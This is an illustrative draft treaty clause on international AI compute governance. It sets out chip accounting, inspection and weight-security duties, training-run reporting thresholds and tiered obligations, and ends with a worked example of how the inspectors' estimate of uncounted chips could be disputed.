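The illustrative clause below allows exit from each duty separately and includes a lighter tier that is harder to enter than to leave. Negotiators would have to settle the figures.

1. A Party's compute includes all AI chips on its territory and all those its government, companies and residents own or rent abroad, in H100-equivalents. Chips in storage count.
2. The duty to admit inspectors to a chip ends when the Inspectorate certifies that it has seen the chip destroyed, or when another Party accepts the duty.
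3. The duties to secure a model's weights and not to transfer them end when independent testers find that a freely available model matches its dangerous capabilities.
4. A Party shall report its research and training runs for as long as it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations within 90 days.
5. A Party enters the lighter tier when its compute, plus the Inspectorate's estimate of what it may have missed, has stayed below 40,000 for 12 months. It shall still declare its compute every 90 days and admit inspectors on request. Paragraphs 3 and 4 continue to apply.
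6. The Inspectorate shall review each Party's duties every year without waiting for a request. No duty ends while an independent panel's finding of a false declaration, hidden training or obstruction is in force.
7. The heavy tier's duties return, without a vote or a new preparation period, on the day a Party orders, rents or restarts chips that would bring its compute to 50,000.
8. Each Party shall pay for the Inspectorate in proportion to its share of the Parties' total compute.

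Paragraph 5 would probably cause the most disputes. With 30,000 chips, State A could begin its 12 months if inspectors thought they might have missed 9,000 more, but not if they thought it might be 10,000. State A would therefore have good reason to give inspectors better records, and its rivals would have good reason to argue for a larger estimate.
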